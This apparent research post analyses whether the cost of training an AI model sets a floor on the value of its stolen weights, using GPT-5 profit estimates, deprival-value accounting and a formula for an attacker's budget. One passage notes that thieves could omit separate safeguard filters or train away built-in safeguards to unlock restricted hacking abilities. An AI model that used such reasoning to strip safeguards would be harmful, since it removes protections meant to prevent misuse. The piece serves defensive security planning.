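The middle estimate for a mid-2026 flagship model is $270 million for the final training run and $3.5 billion for full development. The principle of substitution doesn't support treating such figures as a floor under the weights' value, because it sets a maximum. There is a reasonable argument for a floor, but it applies only to some thieves.

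### The argument for a floor

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are on average more capable than open-weight ones, which makes them attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to states. *CloakLM* supplies more of the reasoning. Weights hold the developer's accumulated investment in a form that is ready to run, and for many companies the model is the entire product, so a competitor who copied it would wipe out the developer's advantage. At its strongest, the argument looks like this:

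1. A developer spends on a model only what it expects to earn back.
2. Those earnings come from the weights.
3. A thief who has the weights can gain at least as much from them as the developer expected to earn.
4. Therefore the weights are worth at least their cost to the thief.

The argument is logically valid. Let *C* be the training cost, *E* the developer's expected earnings, *W* the part of those earnings that comes from the weights, and *V* the value of the weights to the thief. The argument is then that *V* ≥ *W* = *E* ≥ *C*. If any of these steps fails, *V* may still be larger than *C*, but the developer's spending is no longer a reason to think so.

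### Expected and actual earnings

Developers raise money from investors who hope for a profit, so they probably don't regularly spend more on models than they expect to get back. But they form that expectation before training, and the finished model that a thief steals may be worth less than it cost to train.

Suppose a developer trains ten models at $100 million each, expecting one to earn $2 billion and the others nothing. Each model has an expected return of $200 million, so the spending makes sense. Once the developer has tested all ten, nine are worth less than they cost and one is worth twenty times its cost, so cost is a bad guide to the value of any one model's weights. A thief who waits for the release can see which model succeeded.

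A developer may also expect returns that don't come from selling the model. An unprofitable model can show progress, attract customers and help raise money for the next one. Those benefits can justify the developer's spending, but a thief doesn't gain a better reputation with investors by copying the weights.

### What GPT-5 earned

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated whether OpenAI had recovered the cost of developing GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish earnings for single models, so they counted all its sales while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. In March 2026 they revised their estimates, raising the cost of serving users and lowering the cost of marketing.

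| Item | Revised estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to serve paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | about $2 billion |
| Staff who worked on running the products | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Result before research costs | about zero |
| Research and development from 16 April to 7 August | about $5 billion |

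OpenAI therefore spent more than twice as much on research in the four months before the release as it made in gross profit in the four months after it. The 90% interval for the gross margin is 25% to 45%. Even at 45%, gross profit would be $2.7 billion, about half of the research spending.

Counting the computing used by free users as marketing doesn't reverse the result either. Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of the computing that served customers in 2025, so the change would raise the gross profit to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion, still below $5 billion.

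The research figure is harder to defend as the cost of GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025: $8.3 billion on computing, $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data and about $1 billion on other costs. They attributed the spending after the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, to GPT-5. That leaves out older work on reasoning that GPT-5 probably depended on, but includes some work that will help later models. They regarded the calculation as illustrative, though they were fairly confident of its direction.

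GPT-5 also had little time to earn money. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. When Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, up to early March 2026, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but development cost rose to over $7 billion. They thought another three months might be enough to break even. At February's gross profit of about $700 million a month, breaking even would take more than four months.

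The result is different if only the final training run is counted. Epoch AI believed that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, which cost roughly $390 million. A gross profit of $2 billion is at least five times that. So it seems safe to assume that a developer recovers the cost of the final run, which is the figure security writers usually cite, but doubtful that it recovers the full cost of development.

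### Amodei's case that each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei has argued that a developer can lose money every year while each of its models is profitable. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes an example Amodei gave to John Collison, co-founder of Stripe. In the example, each model earns twice its training cost in the following year, and each new model costs ten times as much as the last.

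| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

In the example, the models trained in 2023 and 2024 each earned twice their training cost in revenue, yet the company's losses grew. A developer's losses therefore do not by themselves show that its models are worth less than they cost. But the example leaves out the cost of serving customers. When that is included, a model that earns twice its training cost needs a gross margin of 50% to break even. At GPT-5's margin of about 30%, $200 million of revenue would leave $60 million to cover a training cost of $100 million. At the 85% that Anthropic kept after serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, it would leave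 $170 million.

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gave a version that included serving costs, and stressed that its numbers were stylized. In this example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run and brings in $4 billion, so it makes $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion on the next model. The $1 billion training cost may leave out most of the research that Sevilla and colleagues counted in the GPT-5 study, so the example and the study may conflict less than they seem to. Amodei has an interest in showing that models are profitable, and Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

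He also told Patel that a developer has to buy computing power before it knows how much customers will want. It makes a profit if demand exceeds its forecast, because more of its chips serve customers, and a loss if demand falls short, because more are left for research. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion for April to June 2026. On his account, that profit may be due as much to a low forecast as to the value of any one model.

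### How much of the earnings come from the weights

Patel objected to Amodei that a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. How much a developer can charge depends on how good the alternatives are. The blogger thezvi similarly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. If Patel is right, a good part of the earnings depends on customers expecting the developer's next model to be good too, and a thief gets only the current model.

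The window is short on Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to many different models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that use of a typical model there peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks. If use really halves every six weeks, a thief who steals a model after its peak and needs a month to get it running will miss about 40% of its remaining use. Vercel's customers can switch models more easily than most companies, so these figures probably overstate how fast earnings fall elsewhere. Some older models also stay in use, and 20% of the teams were still using Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 alongside its successor.

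The earnings also depend on staff, marketing and an established product. One way to estimate the weights' share is to subtract the cost of everything else from revenue and see what remains. For GPT-5, the median operating margin before research was −5%, with a 90% interval from −30% to 10%. On $6 billion of revenue, that leaves between a loss of $1.8 billion and a gain of $600 million for the weights. This method undervalues the weights, because OpenAI was spending on free users and marketing in order to grow. But it shows that $6 billion of revenue doesn't imply that the weights are worth billions.

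A thief who enters the market also changes it. Amodei expects the industry to stay profitable because there will be only a few developers, customers will be able to tell their models apart, and high costs will keep others out. He said that a newcomer's main effect would be to lower profit margins. Someone selling an exact copy of a developer's model would lower them further, since customers would choose between the two only on price and service. The developer's expected earnings depended on nobody else having the model, and the theft ended that exclusivity, so the thief can't have those earnings.

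### Models that cost a lot and are free to take

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training run cost an estimated $170 million at cloud prices. Someone who stole the weights from Meta today would gain nothing by it, even though the model may still be useful, because anyone can download them for free.

Someone who stole an open model shortly before its release, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, would have gained only a head start. Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, in October 2026 and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop Apple computers, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either model, so even the assumption that a developer expects to earn back its costs holds only if "earn" is defined very broadly.

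Patience also argues that open models limit what other companies can charge, even if the open models win few customers. So when a good open model appears, comparable closed weights lose value the same day, although the amount spent on training them hasn't changed.

### Shelved and restricted models

Developers train some models that they never release. A developer might spend $150 million on each of two models and earn nothing from either. It might abandon the first because it is no better than its predecessor, and shelve the second because it is extremely good at breaking into computer networks and the developer can't control how people would use it. The first model's weights would be worth almost nothing to a thief, while some attackers would want the second model's weights more than those of any model on sale. If the developer set its security budgets by training cost, it would protect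 both equally.

Banerjee similarly thinks that an unreleased model may be less worth stealing if it wouldn't speed up the thief's own AI research.

Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). A delay can cost a developer sales, so Anthropic presumably thought it was avoiding a worse harm, one that the price of the training run doesn't measure.

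The investment research company Sacra reports that two models Anthropic already offers, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model underneath, so they must have cost nearly the same to develop. They differ in their safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos only through programmes for trusted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. An ordinary company can pay for Fable and would save little by stealing it, but a criminal who wants the restricted hacking abilities can't buy them and would gain whatever those abilities make possible.

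A developer forgoes some profitable uses of its model and refuses to sell others at any price, and a thief may want those uses. Stealing Fable's weights might be enough to get them. If the safeguards are separate programs that check questions and answers, the thief can leave them out. If Anthropic trained the safeguards into the weights, the thief can try to train them away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people who steal a model would be free of the legal, reputational and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely. This freedom is the best support for the claim that a thief can gain at least as much as the developer.

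What a thief gains from stealing weights has no fixed relation to what the model cost to train. If Anthropic opened Mythos to everyone, a thief would gain much less from stealing it, though the training cost would be the same. The gain also falls when open models catch up, which has recently taken six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

### Deprival value

Accountants have dealt with a related problem, which is how to value something that its owner uses and doesn't intend to sell. The economist James Bonbright proposed in *The Valuation of Property* (1937) that an asset is worth what its owner would lose without it. Accountants later called this deprival value:

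deprival value = the lower of (replacement cost, recoverable amount)

recoverable amount = the higher of (net selling price, value in use)

Value in use is the present value of the income from keeping the asset. The IASB, which writes international accounting standards, says it chose the higher figure because a rational manager would sell the asset if selling it brought in more than using it, and would otherwise keep it.

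Suppose a company could replace a machine for $100,000. If the machine will earn $300,000, losing it costs the company $100,000, because the company would buy another. If the machine will earn only $40,000 and would sell for $10,000, losing it costs $40,000, because the company would not spend $100,000 on a replacement that earns $40,000. Replacement cost is therefore the most the machine can be worth to its owner, however much the owner paid for it.

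The ordinary rule is disputed in one case, when an asset would sell for more than it costs to replace. The rule still gives replacement cost, but *Deprival Value and Fair Value* proposes using the selling price, on the grounds that the gap reveals a profitable opportunity to redevelop or redeploy the asset. For weights, this would matter to a thief who could build an equivalent model and knew a buyer who couldn't, which must be a rare combination.

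The rule works well for the thief's side, where the stolen copy is worth what the thief would lose if it were taken away. A thief who could build or download an equivalent would lose the cost of doing so, and one who couldn't would lose the income or other benefit the model would have brought.

It works badly for the developer. Deleting one of its copies would cost it nothing, since it could copy the file again, and training another model wouldn't restore the exclusivity that a theft takes away. Suppose a model would earn its developer another $3 billion, and training an equal one would cost $1 billion:

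| Event | Remaining earnings | Developer's commercial loss | Would a second training run repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire destroys every copy | $3 billion, after a delay | $1 billion, plus earnings lost during the delay | Yes |
| An intelligence agency copies the file and uses it quietly | $3 billion | None | There is nothing to repair |
| A rival copies the file and competes | $2.2 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
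| Someone publishes the file | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | No |

The $1 billion replacement cost limits the developer's loss only in the fire. When someone publishes the file, the developer loses two and a half times that amount, and would need a better model to recover because a second model of the same ability would face the same free competitor. The table also shows that the victim's loss doesn't measure the thief's gain. The intelligence agency may benefit enormously at no commercial cost to the developer, while the person who publishes the file destroys $2.5 billion of the developer's earnings and may receive nothing.

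### When cost is a floor, a ceiling or neither

Stolen weights are worth the smaller of two amounts to the thief. The first, *R*, is what an equivalent model would cost the thief, including the cost of waiting for it. The second, *U*, is what the thief would gain from having the model, after paying to run it. The developer's training cost *C* is a floor under the value of the weights only if *R* and *U* are both at least *C*, and it is a ceiling if either is at most *C*.

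| Thief and model | Comparison with the developer's cost | What the cost is |
|---|---|---|
| State short of chips, new model, important use | *R* and *U* both higher | A floor |
| Competent rival, model a year old | *R* lower | A ceiling |
| Fraud gang that would otherwise rent a model | *R* and *U* both lower | A ceiling |
| Group that can't build a model and wants a restricted ability | No limit from *R*, and *U* could be higher or lower | Neither, until someone estimates *U* |

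Using such a narrow figure helps security writers somewhat. If a rival would have spent $1.9 billion to match a 2026 flagship at release, and expected to earn more than that, the $270 million cost of the final run is a very safe floor under the value of the stolen weights. After about ten months it is no longer a safe floor, unless the delay itself would be expensive for the rival.

Training cost is therefore most credible as a floor when the model is recent and the thief was already trying to build one, and least credible when the model is old or an open model would meet the thief's needs. For a dangerous ability that nobody sells, an analyst would do better to start with what the attacker could do with the model than with the developer's cost.

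### How much an attacker would spend

The same reasoning limits what a thief who cares only about money should pay for an attempt:

largest sensible budget = chance of success × (avoided cost − extra running costs)

The extra running costs are those the thief would not have had without the stolen model. A rival that would have run its own model anyway should count only the difference between the two models' running costs. The chance of success multiplies both terms because a thief who fails has nothing to run.

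Suppose a rival could build an equivalent of a year-old flagship for $190 million. Keeping a stolen copy hidden would require private servers that cost an extra $20 million over its useful life, and the chance of success is 10%. The limit is then 10% of $170 million, or $17 million. Using the developer's full $3.5 billion as the avoided cost, with the same extra server cost, would give $348 million, about twenty times as much. A gang that would otherwise spend $50,000 on renting access would need two months of chips at $39,000 a month to run the stolen model, so its limit is below zero even if success is certain.

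Avoided cost understates what the weights are worth to a thief who also gains time. If having the model earlier would bring the rival another $100 million, the limit rises to $27 million. For a thief who could never have built the model, the formula has to use the benefit of using it instead of avoided cost. RAND considers state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. At a 50% chance of success, spending that much would make sense only if the weights, or whatever else the operation obtained, were worth at least $2 billion to the state.

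The limit doesn't predict what the rival will spend, partly because the chance of success depends on the budget. Suppose the rival could get a 10% chance for $5 million or a 15% chance for $15 million. Both budgets are below their respective limits of $17 million and $25.5 million. But the additional $10 million buys five percentage points, which are worth only $8.5 million, so the rival should stop at $5 million.

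A failed attempt can harm the attacker in other ways too. Banerjee suggests that developers would tighten security after a theft, so an attacker might have only one chance, though he thinks several may well be possible. An attacker who expects only one may wait for a more valuable model, even when the present one is worth more than the attempt would cost. A state also has to consider retaliation, but it may gain code, emails and research methods from the same break-in. Estimates of the chance of success are mostly guesswork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, so there is no record to calculate a rate from.

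The formula is rough, but it can be used to test claims about deterrence. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes a chip with the model's weights built into it, which would raise the cost of extracting them from about $1,000 to at least $50,000. The paper describes this as a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and recommends additional protection for frontier models. But if a thief would otherwise have paid the full training cost, an extraction cost of $50,000 would be a deterrent only if the chance of success were below 10% for the cheapest of these models and below 1% for the most expensive. The same cost could easily deter someone who would otherwise have downloaded a free model that was nearly as good.
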